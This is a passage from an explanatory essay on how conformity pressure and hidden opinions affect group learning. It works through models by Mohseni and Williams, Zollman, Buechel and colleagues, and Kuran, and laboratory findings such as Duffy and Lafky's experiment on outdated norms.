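Declarations move ℓ up and down, but its average value after the next declaration always equals its present value. Suppose, as before, that q is one half, so ℓ is 1, and that the speaker's neighbours all deny the truth. She contradicts them a quarter of the time, which lowers ℓ to 0.23, and goes along with them three quarters of the time, which raises ℓ to 1.26, so the average is still 1.

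The quantity ℓ is a martingale, meaning that its average stays constant, and a martingale that cannot go below zero must eventually converge. It cannot converge to certainty in the falsehood, because ℓ would then be infinite and its average would have changed. It also cannot converge to a value in between if declarations still carry information, since each new one would shift it. It therefore converges to zero, which is certainty in the truth. Public declarations follow belief. Once the public credence in the truth stays above one half and everybody declares the truth, no one dissents again, because only a person who thought the truth less likely than not would do so, and her declaration would pull the public credence back down.

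All this requires declarations to keep carrying information, which depends on the evidence people might receive and on their willingness to act on it. Mohseni and Williams assume unbounded evidence, meaning that some possible piece of evidence could overturn any credence short of certainty. Smith and Sørensen, whose theorem the proof uses, show what can happen otherwise. In one of their examples, where nobody wants to fit in, private evidence can move a person who starts at one half no lower than 0.4 and no higher than about 0.67. People decide in turn whether to invest in a project that is in fact good, with equal amounts to win or lose. The group settles on investing three times out of four and on staying out the rest of the time.

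Some speakers must also be fully or almost fully truth-seeking. If everyone's α were one half or less, a unanimous community would never change its publicly stated opinion, even if it was wrong, because no credence would be high enough to make anyone dissent. Economists call this pooling. Everyone does the same thing regardless of what they privately know, so their actions reveal nothing about it.

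The published argument has a small gap, because the theorem Mohseni and Williams cite covers people who all have the same preferences, while their speakers differ in α. Smith and Sørensen's results for groups with mixed preferences point to the same conclusion, though. They find that differences in preference can stall learning short of certainty only if some people want to do the opposite of others in the same circumstances, whereas Mohseni and Williams's speakers all become more willing to declare x as their credence in it rises.

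Conformity is much more dangerous when evidence depends on somebody acting on the unpopular view. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents learn nothing new about an option that nobody tries, so their communities can stay wrong indefinitely. By contrast, a citizen who publicly backs Caesar still hears the news about Pompeia.

A correct consensus can take a very long time to form, even when it is inevitable. In an earlier version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed that the average wait for such a consensus to begin is infinite unless some evidence settles the question outright. Mohseni and Williams treat the long run as background and focus on simulations of 100 turns, in which each member of a 20-person community speaks about five times.

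### When listeners misjudge the pressure

The convergence proof also assumes that listeners allow for conformity correctly. Listeners who don't can become far too confident. Suppose ten people in turn agree with unanimous neighbours, and each starts from a credence of one half and judges only by her own evidence. On the earlier figures, each agreement should multiply a listener's odds on x by about 1.26, so all ten should multiply them by about 10, slightly more than two declarations from people with divided neighbours would. A listener who took all ten for frank opinions would multiply the odds by 3 each time, or by about 59,000 in total, and would be almost certain of x.

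Much smaller mistakes can matter if they accumulate. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies people who learn from one another's choices but slightly misjudge how tastes vary among them. An arbitrarily small misjudgement can leave everyone certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is. If people observe each other privately and there are only finitely many possible answers, they still learn the truth when the error is small enough. But if everyone sees every action, as in Mohseni and Williams's model, learning can fail even with finitely many answers and a very small error. People eventually act almost entirely on the public record, so their actions add hardly any new evidence that could correct a misreading of it.

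A steady supply of public evidence, or a few people who act on their own evidence alone, can make learning robust to small errors. Mohseni and Williams's honest speakers don't act on their own evidence alone, because they also rely on the public record. Frick and colleagues did not model a wish to agree with one's neighbours, so their result is a warning about conformity only by analogy. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, find something similar when people pass messages along chains. Slight uncertainty about how often messages change on the way makes it impossible to learn from long chains, however many chains there are.

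Some errors are harmless or even useful. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) mentions a finding by Arieli and colleagues that people who slightly underrate the quality of others' information can make fewer mistakes in the long run.

How well do real listeners do? Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, points out that exaggeration need not destroy information. If everyone inflates her opinion by the same amount, a careful listener can deflate it again. The trouble starts when some speakers feel more pressure than others and listeners can't tell which. (In Mohseni and Williams's model even equal pressure would lose information, because a speaker with only two things to say cannot exaggerate by degrees.)

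Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, how far they agreed with statements on matters such as removing Confederate statues. He promised some of them anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the position that students regarded as acceptable on campus. They were also 25 to 50 per cent less informative about the students' characteristics and behaviour, by a standard measure of information. Other students predicted the average shift fairly well, but most did not foresee that its size would depend mainly on political ideology, with moderates and conservatives shifting more than liberals.

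The published version of the study added a second campus. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, that students tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic unless someone drew their attention to social image. The evidence comes from one kind of community and concerns topics where opinions are partly matters of value, but it counts against assuming that listeners correctly allow for conformity pressure without being prompted.

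An observer who follows the same people for long enough has a better chance of working out what they believe. Mohseni and Williams's listeners apply the same community-wide distribution of α to each new declaration and never learn who tends to be outspoken. In *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure*, Tang, Adler and colleagues (2023) give the observer a full record of everyone's declarations. Each person in their model has a fixed belief, 0 or 1, and repeatedly declares an opinion. The probability that she declares 1 is γμ/(γμ + 1 − μ), where μ is the share of 1s among the declarations she has heard, and γ is above 1 if she believes 1 and below 1 if she believes 0.

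If only a tenth of the declarations a person hears are 1 (μ = 0.1), she declares 1 about 18 per cent of the time if her γ is 2, and about 5 per cent if it is 0.5. She usually says 0 in either case, but an observer with a long record of declarations can tell the two kinds of people apart. Tang and colleagues prove that their estimates eventually identify everyone's true belief, even as declarations approach unanimity. The estimates need more data near unanimity, because at μ = 0.01 the two rates are only about 2 and 0.5 per cent. The method works because people in the model sometimes declare their true belief despite the pressure and never change their minds.

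### Drawing out hidden opinions

A group can also change what its members say. Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation effects*, model a committee whose members have fixed private views. They count a decision as distorted if the members' stated opinions produce a different majority than a secret ballot would have.

Each member's view is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 favours the proposal. Members speak in turn and can say only "against", which counts as 0.25, or "for", which counts as 0.75. A speaker takes a weighted average of her own view and the mean of what others have said, and then voices whichever option is closer. Call the weight on the others m. (Imbert and colleagues write it as α, but it measures conformity, so it runs in the opposite direction to Mohseni and Williams's α.)

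If m is 0.5 and everyone so far has said "against", a member whose view is 0.7 gets 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475, so she says "against" too. She would need a view above 0.75 to say "for". If one of four earlier speakers had said "for", a view above 0.625 would have been enough.

When five members spoke once each in random order, the decision was distorted in 2 per cent of cases at m = 0.1, 16 per cent at 0.5 and 31 per cent at 0.7. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. Above m = 2/3, the first speaker determines the decision, because even a member with a view of 1 won't contradict a unanimous group.

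The simplest remedy is to let everyone speak again. At m = 0.5, a committee of five made just over a third as many distorted decisions after three rounds as after one, and further rounds made no difference. The members with the firmest views dissent first, which brings the average closer to the middle and frees those with milder views to dissent too. In Mohseni and Williams's model, divided neighbours free speakers in much the same way. Larger groups gained more, with distortion falling by half in groups of three and to a seventh of its original level in groups of 25. Above m = 2/3, extra rounds did not help.

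If members speak in order of their views, so that one camp goes first, distortion after one round can be 2.5 times as high as with a random order, and the errors all favour that camp. Making dissent more welcome can also greatly reduce distortion, which rises steeply as m goes from about 0.4 to 0.7.

Letting people express finer shades of opinion can reduce or increase distortion. A member who can say "rather for" may dissent mildly where she would not have dissented outright. At m = 0.7, allowing four answers instead of two cut distortion in a group of five from 31 to 10 per cent after three rounds. At m = 0.3, it raised distortion from 0.9 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent. Members could also use finer answers to exaggerate and pull the group their way, but the model leaves this out.

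These remedies bring a public decision closer to what members privately think, which improves the decision only if their private views are sound. Members in the model do not learn from each other, so it cannot show whether hearing more dissent also makes a committee better informed.

A secret ballot would remove much of the pressure to conform, but scientific panels often have to attach names to opinions. In 2007 the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a compromise of the kind Imbert and colleagues suggest, in which members vote in secret, then disclose and explain their votes. Some pressure remains, because a member who knows her vote will become public, and thinks she knows how the others will vote, may still vote with them.

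## When does conformity make a group more accurate?

A committee member can vote against her own first opinion without making the decision worse. If the colleagues she gives way to each looked into the matter independently, their majority view is more likely to be right than hers, whatever her motive for giving way. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, whom Weatherall and O'Connor quote, suggested in 1998 that people presumably evolved to imitate because it let them benefit from others' hard-won knowledge.

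### Following the majority

Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, models agents who each get one private signal about which of two beliefs is true. The signal is right with probability 1 − ε. Each agent first states an opinion based on her signal, then in later rounds adopts the opinion that most of her neighbours hold. No further evidence arrives. An agent who trusts her neighbours' judgement and one who fears their disapproval would behave identically under this rule, so conformity pressure can also make the group more accurate, at least in what people say.

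Suppose three people have independent signals, each right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, rising to 90.1 per cent with nine people. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 follows this reasoning, which also shows that a majority is less accurate than one person when each signal is more often wrong than right. If each signal is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

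Someone who copied one of the three at random would still be right 70 per cent of the time. She does better by siding with the majority more often than random copying would lead her to. Efferson (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, uses "conformity" only for this exaggerated tendency.

Repeated copying soon stops helping. In a complete network with an odd number of people who count their own opinions too, everyone holds the majority view after one round, and further rounds change nothing. On a long ring where each person counts her own opinion and her two neighbours', the first round raises accuracy from 70 to 78.4 per cent and the second to about 80.2, but further rounds never raise it above 80.6. Two adjacent people who agree never change their minds, because each always sees at least two votes out of three for her view, so a pair who both start out wrong stay wrong.

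In his later survey of the field, Zollman notes that such groups often end in lasting disagreement, especially when links are few. He adds that people who respond to their neighbours in every round count the same opinions repeatedly, which gives extra weight to whoever has the most links. If everyone's first opinion is equally reliable, the majority is most often right in networks where everyone has the same number of links, such as the ring and the complete network, and less often right in stars and small worlds. If some people are more reliable than others, the more reliable people should have more links.

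Experiments partly support the theory. According to Zollman's survey, many subjects in two experiments followed the majority of their neighbours, particularly when they knew little about the network's shape. In two others, group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of well-connected people. But in another experiment a small-world network did better than the complete network, which the theory does not predict.

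Zollman (2010) also found that conformity can do harm, and that some ways of reducing its effect don't help even when it does. Changing how much contact people have is also unreliable, since Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact sometimes, but not always, helps a group reach agreement and truth. A model that represents opinions as numbers makes it easier to see how an attempt to reduce conformity can fail.

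### When people misstate their opinions

Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, model people who shade their opinions towards those around them, for example when forecasting economic growth. If x is what a person really thinks and q is the average of what her neighbours say, she states

s = (1 − δ)x + δq

Here δ is her degree of conformity, which is 0 for an honest person and close to 1 for someone who says almost exactly what her neighbours say. (The model also allows negative values, for people who exaggerate their differences.) With x = 60, q = 20 and δ = 0.5, she says 40, and her neighbours hear only that number. After each round of talk, everyone revises her true opinion by averaging it with her neighbours' statements.

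If everybody influences everybody else at least indirectly, and opinions settle at all, they settle on a single number that everyone both believes and states. That number is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. Person i's weight is

vᵢ = (1 − δᵢ)cᵢ / Σⱼ(1 − δⱼ)cⱼ

where cᵢ is her centrality, a measure of how much others listen to her that gives more credit for listeners who are themselves influential. Conforming lowers a person's own weight and raises everyone else's.

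If everyone conforms to the same degree, the factor (1 − δ) cancels and the final consensus is exactly what honest people would have reached. Making everyone equally more honest would not improve accuracy, though it might help the group reach consensus sooner. Buechel and colleagues give an example of two people who start at 0 and 100 and listen to each other to different degrees. If both are honest, the gap between them shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in each round, and if both have δ = 0.5, it shrinks to 60 per cent. After five rounds, the gap is about 1 for the honest pair and about 8 for the conforming pair.

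Accuracy changes when some people conform more than others. In one example, ten people in a star network start with equally reliable opinions, and each averages her own opinion and her neighbours' statements with equal weights. The table compares the accuracy of their consensus with that of a plain average of independent opinions.

| Who conforms (δ = 0.8) | Hub's share of the influence | Consensus is as accurate as a plain average of |
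|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36 per cent | 5.8 people |
| Everybody | 36 per cent | 5.8 people |
| Only the hub | 10 per cent | 10 people |
| Everybody except the hub | 74 per cent | 1.8 people |

When members are honest, the group wastes almost half its information because the hub's opinion counts for too much. A conformist hub eliminates this problem. Persuading only the hub to speak frankly would therefore reduce conformity but make the group less accurate.

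In Weatherall and O'Connor's wheel, by contrast, a conformist hub helped make the group less accurate. She sees everyone's results, so she has more evidence than anyone else, and the group does worse when she doesn't act on it. The star's hub, however, starts with only one opinion, which is no better than anyone else's, and the group becomes more accurate when she passes on other people's opinions instead of her own.

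Under the general rule in Buechel and colleagues, more conformity by one member improves the consensus if her influence multiplied by the variance of her first opinion exceeds the group's expected squared error. In one of their examples, a person with 80 per cent of the influence has a variance of 6, and her partner has a variance of 4. If both are honest, the expected squared error is 0.8² × 6 + 0.2² × 4 = 4. It rises to 4.9 if the less influential partner conforms with δ = 5/9, but falls to 2.4, the lowest possible value, if the influential one conforms with δ = 5/6.

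It is unclear whether conformists in real groups are placed where they would make the group more accurate. Buechel and colleagues cite psychological evidence that opinion leaders tend to conform less than other people. Their model explains this, since people who don't conform gain influence, but these people may or may not have the most accurate opinions.

The model also makes it easy for information to spread, because people can state any number, not just yes or no. A conformist therefore still reveals part of what she thinks, and she reveals the rest over many rounds. The first opinions must also be independent and free of shared bias. If they average 10 points too high, the consensus will be too high by the same amount, whoever conforms.

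### Speeding up agreement and slowing it down

Weatherall and O'Connor found two cases in which conformity helps, and it works in opposite ways in each. It speeds up adoption of the better arm in cycles, and it improves choices in complete networks whose members also experiment.

The gain in speed on the cycle resembles the benefit in Zollman's model, because an agent can follow a neighbour's switch to arm B instead of waiting for more evidence. Following the neighbour helps her only if the neighbour had good grounds for switching, and in these simulations agents who start with the wrong arm spread their choice in the same way.

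In complete networks, conformity helps by delaying agreement in belief. Zollman's survey lists other ways to do that, including sparser networks and members with unreasonably strong initial opinions. All of these methods slow a group down, and as Rosenstock and colleagues showed for sparse networks, the delay is worthwhile only when the problem is hard. A group could also keep minority views under consideration by asking some members to test them, which wouldn't require anyone to hide what she thinks.

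### Mixed groups

If conformity usually does harm, weakening it should usually help. Fazelpour and Steel asked whether demographic diversity can weaken it. They were responding to experiments such as one by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), in which three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery for five minutes before a newcomer joined them. Groups identified the culprit more often when the newcomer came from outside their fraternity or sorority, although they felt less sure of their answer and thought the discussion had gone less well. Such experiments are usually small, and it is hard to rule out that people from different backgrounds solved the problem in different ways. In a simulation, the modeller can make the two demographic groups identical in every other respect.

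The ten agents in their conformity simulation all see one another's results. Arm A pays out with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.51, and each agent pulls her chosen arm 1,000 times a round for 3,000 rounds. An agent's payoff from arm A is

u(A) = (1 − κ)p + κ(Nᴬ/N)

where p is the success rate she expects from A and κ is her conformist tendency, from 0 to 1. N counts everyone in her circle, including herself, and Nᴬ counts only the members of her own social group who chose A in the last round. Outsiders therefore raise N without adding to Nᴬ.

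Suppose an agent has learned the true rates while her whole social group, herself included, has been choosing A. She switches to B if (1 − κ) × 0.01 is greater than κ times her group's share of the ten. In a uniform group that share is 1, so she switches only if κ is below about 0.0099. In an evenly mixed group the share is one half, and the limit rises to about 0.0196. (One of Fazelpour and Steel's footnotes gives the gap between the arms as 0.1, which would make these limits roughly nine times as high, but their results fit the smaller gap better.)

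The values of κ they report in detail are 0, 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.0125, then, an informed agent acts on her knowledge in an evenly mixed group but not in a uniform one. At 0.025 she does so in neither, so diversity no longer helps her act on what she knows, and it also allows the two social groups to settle on different arms. This fits their finding that mixed groups did better than uniform ones only under weak pressure. A significant portion of the uniform groups that chose the wrong arm contained members who privately preferred the right one.

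Under weak pressure, a single outsider among ten was enough to improve the group's choices. This is probably because she is the only member of her social group, so she follows her own judgement until κ reaches about 0.09, and everyone else sees her results. Real newcomers, however, often do need the group's approval. Fazelpour and Steel acknowledge that strong pressure within a majority may go together with pressure on minorities to assimilate, and they cite research that tends to find negative effects when a few women join a predominantly male field. In their model, all agents have the same status and the same tendency to conform.

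In a separate simulation, agents felt no pressure to conform but discounted data from the other social group. The arms were harder to tell apart, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. In complete networks split evenly between the two groups, agents who gave outsiders' data one fortieth of the usual weight chose better than agents who trusted everyone fully. Agents who gave it one two-hundredth of the usual weight chose worse than those with full trust. Distrust helped because it stopped misleading results from persuading everyone at once. It gave no lasting benefit on the cycle, where results already spread slowly. Fazelpour and Steel warn managers against concluding that they should encourage distrust among their staff.

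### What the benefit depends on

The case for following the majority is strongest when people can share opinions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose an old drug cures half of all patients and three doctors each try a new one on ten patients. One doctor sees nine recoveries and the other two see four each. They judge the new drug worse by two votes to one, because each vote counts equally however strong the result behind it. Yet together they have seen 17 recoveries in 30 patients, or 57 per cent, which favours the new drug. Weatherall and O'Connor argue that sharing data tends to remove any benefit of conformity, and that the benefit Zollman identified is real but arises only where people need conformity to pool what they know.

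The effect of conformity also depends on whether the group has more to learn. Once nine people have adopted the majority view under Zollman's rule, a discovery by one of them changes nothing, because the other eight outvote her. This does no harm in his model, where no discoveries occur after the start. When there is more to discover, conformity can delay the group in reaching the truth, as in Mohseni and Williams's model, or prevent it from doing so indefinitely, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's.

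A group gains little from following its majority when members make the same mistakes, even if they have only opinions to share and nothing more to learn. Suppose nine people are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, their majority is right 90.1 per cent of the time. This falls to 78.4 per cent if they rely on three sources, with three people to each, and to 70 per cent, the same as a single person, if they all rely on one.

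The order in which people speak can do the same damage. Zollman's agents all state their first opinions before hearing anyone else's. If the second and third of three people instead repeat whatever the first one says, their unanimous verdict is right only 70 per cent of the time. The favourable case requires people to speak frankly at first and defer to the majority only afterwards. But anyone who fears disapproval has a reason to guess the majority's view before speaking.

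## Why do people hide their views, and why can the hiding end suddenly?

People judge what the majority thinks mostly from what others say, and those others may be guessing too. A society can therefore keep publicly supporting something that most of its members privately dislike. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. His theory explains why this can last for decades and then end within weeks. He published it in April 1989, in an article about unforeseen revolutions, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell.

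### What a speaker weighs

In a passage that Econlib quotes, Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* defines a person's private preference as what he "would express in the absence of social pressures". His public preference is the one he conveys to others. Kuran reserves the term "preference falsification" for people who pretend, so merely keeping quiet doesn't count. Tactical voting doesn't count either, since nobody is watching inside a polling booth.

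Someone deciding what to say might consider how it will affect the outcome, how it will affect her reputation, and how much she values speaking her mind. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) leaves out the effect on the outcome, because one person's voice has almost no effect on which government a country gets. Each person in the model therefore takes the outcome as given, however much she cares about it. This is reasonable for a nation but less so for a committee of five, where one honest speech might change the decision.

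Let x be her private preference, from 0 if she is wholly for the government to 1 if she is wholly for the opposition. Let S be the share of the public that openly supports the opposition. (Kuran gives influential people more weight in this share, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.) Everyone publicly backs one side or the other. If she backs the government, her payoff is

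f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

and if she backs the opposition, it is

F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F are the rewards of belonging to each camp. They grow with the camp's size because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. She joins the opposition when the second payoff is larger than the first. As S, the share of open dissenters, rises, the second payoff rises and the first falls, so they can cross only once. Her threshold is the value of S at which they cross.

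Kuran leaves the exact shape of these functions open. Suppose each camp's reward simply equals its share of the public, and honesty is worth 0.6 times the closeness of the two positions. She then joins the opposition if S + 0.6x is greater than (1 − S) + 0.6(1 − x), which simplifies to

S > 0.8 − 0.6x

Someone who wholly favours the opposition still waits to support it publicly until 20 per cent of the public has done so. Someone exactly in the middle waits for 50 per cent, and someone who wholly favours the government still switches to the opposition when more than 80 per cent of the public has.

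Kuran's model includes honesty to explain why some people switch sides before others. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, people cared only about their own gains and losses, so they switched as soon as they would benefit. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978–79, and that some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen.

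The speakers in Mohseni and Williams's model also have thresholds, but these depend on their neighbours instead of the whole society. A speaker who gives truth and agreement equal weight (α = 0.5) and has a credence of 0.9 in an unpopular claim declares it when more than 10% of her neighbours do. With a credence of 0.6, she waits until more than 40% do.

### Ten people

Kuran's best-known example is a society of ten people whose thresholds for dissent are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person dissents whatever the others do, so 10 per cent of the society is dissenting. The next two will join only if 20 per cent are already dissenting, so nobody follows.

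Now suppose that the second person has an unpleasant experience with the government and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. One dissenter is now enough for her to join, which raises the share of dissenters to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30 per cent, which is enough for the fourth. This continues until the ninth person has joined and only the tenth stays loyal. The next table compares these two societies with two others.

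| Thresholds (per cent) | Average | Open dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, and 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 1 |

In the third society, the second person has the same unpleasant experience, but the third person is slightly more cautious, so the movement stops at two people. People in the fourth society are, on average, by far the most ready to rebel, yet only one dissents. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose threshold models Kuran built on, had already stressed that groups with similar average preferences can behave very differently because the exact spread of thresholds matters.

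A false rumour can have the same effect as a real change in someone's views. If everyone in the first society wrongly believed that two people were already dissenting, the second and third people would join in. That would make three actual dissenters, and the rest would follow, up to the ninth.

But discontent alone may achieve nothing. In one case in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a fifth of the public wholly favours the opposition, but nobody says so because even these people won't go first. If people came to expect that more than 15 per cent would dissent, everybody would end up in the opposition. Kuran measures this hidden potential as the size of the resulting change minus the size of the push needed to start it, which here is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ten-person society, one more person's grievance can start such a change because somebody there already dissents unconditionally.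 Kuran also cites a study by Snyder and Tilly that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### Surprising beforehand and obvious afterwards

An observer could foresee a shift like the one in the second society only by knowing everyone's threshold quite precisely, but people who hide their views also hide their thresholds. Opposition leaders face the same difficulty as the secret police. In early 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted victory while telling close associates that the Shah would probably survive. In December 1978 his aides were still trying to arrange a new place of exile for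 him, since he could stay in France only for a limited time.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the events of 1989. He argued that east Europeans who hid their dislike of communism had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

After a revolution, people can safely describe their old grievances, and historians find plenty of them. This testimony is biased, since people who were content under the old regime now have reason to say they always opposed it. Kuran remarks that almost any writer with a little imagination can then explain the revolution in a way that suits almost any social theory. Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution took the world by surprise and yet was the inevitable outcome of a long process.

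Unanimous public support for the new government is no better evidence of people's private views than unanimous support for the old one was. In the ten-person example, the ninth dissenter joined only after eight others had, and she may have preferred the old government all along. Kuran thinks this is partly why revolutionary regimes so often repress and indoctrinate people who risked their lives for them. Their leaders remember how quickly the old government lost its support.

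### When people stop hearing the arguments

Kuran argues in his book that people who hide what they want must also hide what they know. To be believed, someone who pretends to favour trade quotas must give reasons for them and avoid mentioning the evidence that turned her against them. Public discussion then fills with arguments that the speakers don't believe, and their real arguments drop out of it.

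People can investigate only a few questions for themselves. On everything else they rely on what they hear, so when others hide their views, their private beliefs drift towards the official view. If one generation dislikes an institution but never criticises it in public, the next generation hears only praise and keeps the institution out of sincere approval. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a short summary of the theory, describes thoughts that are first "unthinkable" and eventually "unthought".

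Kuran expects the effect to be strongest where people depend on others for information and no dissenters are left to remind them of the alternatives. It should be weaker where people can judge from their own experience, such as when shoppers see empty shelves.

This drift also makes a sudden reversal less likely. Under the formula above, if a person's private preference falls from 1 to 0.5, her threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If enough people change in this way, the hidden opposition disappears, and an anonymous poll would show that the public really does support the government. Mohseni and Williams's listeners could protect themselves by giving little weight to declarations made under pressure, but people can't adjust in this way for arguments they have never heard.

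The claim is plausible but harder to test than the claim about thresholds, because a society that has forgotten an objection looks much like one that considered and rejected it.

### Statements as signs of loyalty

In Kuran's model, the pressure on a speaker depends on how many people are on each side. The economist Glenn Loury thinks it also depends on who they are. Listeners cannot see a speaker's values, Loury (1994) notes in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, so they try to infer them from what she says. If a community's known enemies often make a certain argument, a loyal member who makes it risks being taken for an enemy. Loury suggests that in a part of south Florida where everybody hates Castro, a person who merely proposes studying normal relations with Cuba loses her good standing.

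Such a suspicion can become justified because people respond to it by staying silent. Suppose ten people in a community of 100 reject its aims, and those ten and 40 of the loyal members see merit in some awkward argument. If all 50 voice it, only 20 per cent of the speakers are disloyal. Now suppose 35 of the 40 loyal members decide that speaking isn't worth the suspicion, while the ten, who have less standing to lose, carry on. Ten of the remaining 15 speakers, or 67 per cent, are then disloyal. Listeners are now right to be suspicious, and the five loyal members who still speak have more reason to stop. Loury calls this kind of pattern an equilibrium, in which each person is content with what she does given what everyone else does.

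Having an ally made dissent easier in Asch's experiments, but in Loury's account a disreputable ally makes the speaker look disreputable too. Moderates who fear being mistaken for zealots therefore keep quiet, and public debate can end up more polarized than the public's actual views. Loury compares this to Gresham's law, by which people spend bad money and hoard good money.

In a later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury writes that a candid speaker risks "not only being refuted but being classified". Good evidence may protect her from refutation, but listeners can't tell from it whose side she is on.

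Loury says that some people who complain of political correctness are really lamenting that their views are unpopular. His examples of stifled speech involve varied groups, including American communists in the early Cold War, black Americans whom other black Americans accuse of courting white favour, and Muslims critical of Islam.

### Herds with nothing to hide

People can also all do the same thing, and then switch together, without hiding anything or wanting to fit in. This happens in informational cascades, which the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled in 1992.

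Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Each has one private clue about which is better, and each clue is right 70 per cent of the time. The first person follows her clue. The second follows hers too, even if it conflicts with the first person's choice and leaves the evidence evenly balanced. If both choose restaurant A, the third should choose A even if her own clue favours B, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after her.

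If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the third. Each pair has a 0.49 chance of both being right and a 0.09 chance of both being wrong, so the crowd ends up in the wrong restaurant about 16 per cent of the time (0.09/(0.49 + 0.09)). Adding people to the queue doesn't reduce this error rate, but having more people vote independently would.

A third person whose clue favoured B still thinks A is probably better, with a credence of 0.7. Nobody hears her evidence, but she would gladly share it if asked.

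Cascades can end suddenly too. Even if a thousand diners have chosen A, their choices rest on only two clues, and the diners can work this out. A single new public clue in favour of B would balance the evidence for the next person whose own clue favours B. She would then follow her own clue, and the crowd would start learning again. In Kuran's society, the equivalent shock is news about what other people think. An accurate secret ballot could start a revolution without revealing anything new about the government. A ballot asking the diners which restaurant is better would only confirm that they all prefer A.

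### An outdated norm in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely show what people privately wanted. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) avoided this problem by assigning people's preferences in an experiment. They put 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, into 24 groups of 12, and each group played two games of 20 periods. Everyone began with a private preference for X. One by one, in random order, their preferences switched permanently to Y. In every period, each student chose X or Y without seeing the others' current choices, and then learned how many had chosen each.

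A student who chose what she privately preferred earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group making the same choice. If she chose the other option, the share was multiplied by $3 in half of the groups (weak pressure to conform) and by $6.43 in the rest (strong pressure). When everybody else chooses X, a student who prefers Y earns $0.75 by choosing Y. She earns $3 by choosing X under weak pressure and $6.43 under strong pressure. She earns more by choosing Y once at least three others do under weak pressure, or at least five under strong pressure.

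Duffy and Lafky also varied how much the students knew about one another. In half of the groups, exactly one person changed preference each period, so everyone could work out how many had changed. In the other groups, there was a 75 per cent chance of a change each period, so the students could only estimate the number. In every game, all the students had changed preference before the end.

| Pressure and pace of change | Choices against own preference | Periods before a quarter of the group chose Y | Further periods until everyone did | Groups that never switched |
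|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady | 9 per cent | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 of 6 |
| Weak, random | 11 per cent | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Strong, steady | 24 per cent | 10.5 | 1.0 | 1 of 6 |
| Strong, random | 31 per cent | 11.3 | 2.0 | 1 of 6 |

The first column of results covers both games, and the two columns of averages cover the second. Under strong pressure, groups began to change later but then changed much faster, as expected from Kuran's theory. The delay is less certain than the speed, because Duffy and Lafky counted the two groups that never switched as starting in period 21. Without those groups, the averages of 10.5 and 11.3 drop to between eight and ten, and the delay in the random groups is no longer statistically significant.

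Those two groups, out of the 12 under strong pressure, kept choosing X almost without exception through both games. By the end of each game all 12 members preferred Y, and each could have earned $9 a period instead of $6.43 if they had switched together. None of the 12 groups under weak pressure kept a norm that all its members had privately stopped supporting.

Duffy and Lafky found that uncertainty about others' preferences made no clear difference once they accounted for the slower pace of change in the random groups. They report that a similar experiment by Smerdon and colleagues did find that bad norms lasted longer when people were unsure what others wanted. The students at Irvine knew the rule by which preferences changed, but most real groups have no such knowledge, so misjudging what others think could do more harm outside the laboratory.

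In Duffy and Lafky's experiment, participants who were paid to conform and could see the totals after every round usually stopped hiding their views eventually. Because the payments created the incentive to conform, the experiment cannot show how strongly people wish to conform without them.

### Can anyone see a threshold in advance?

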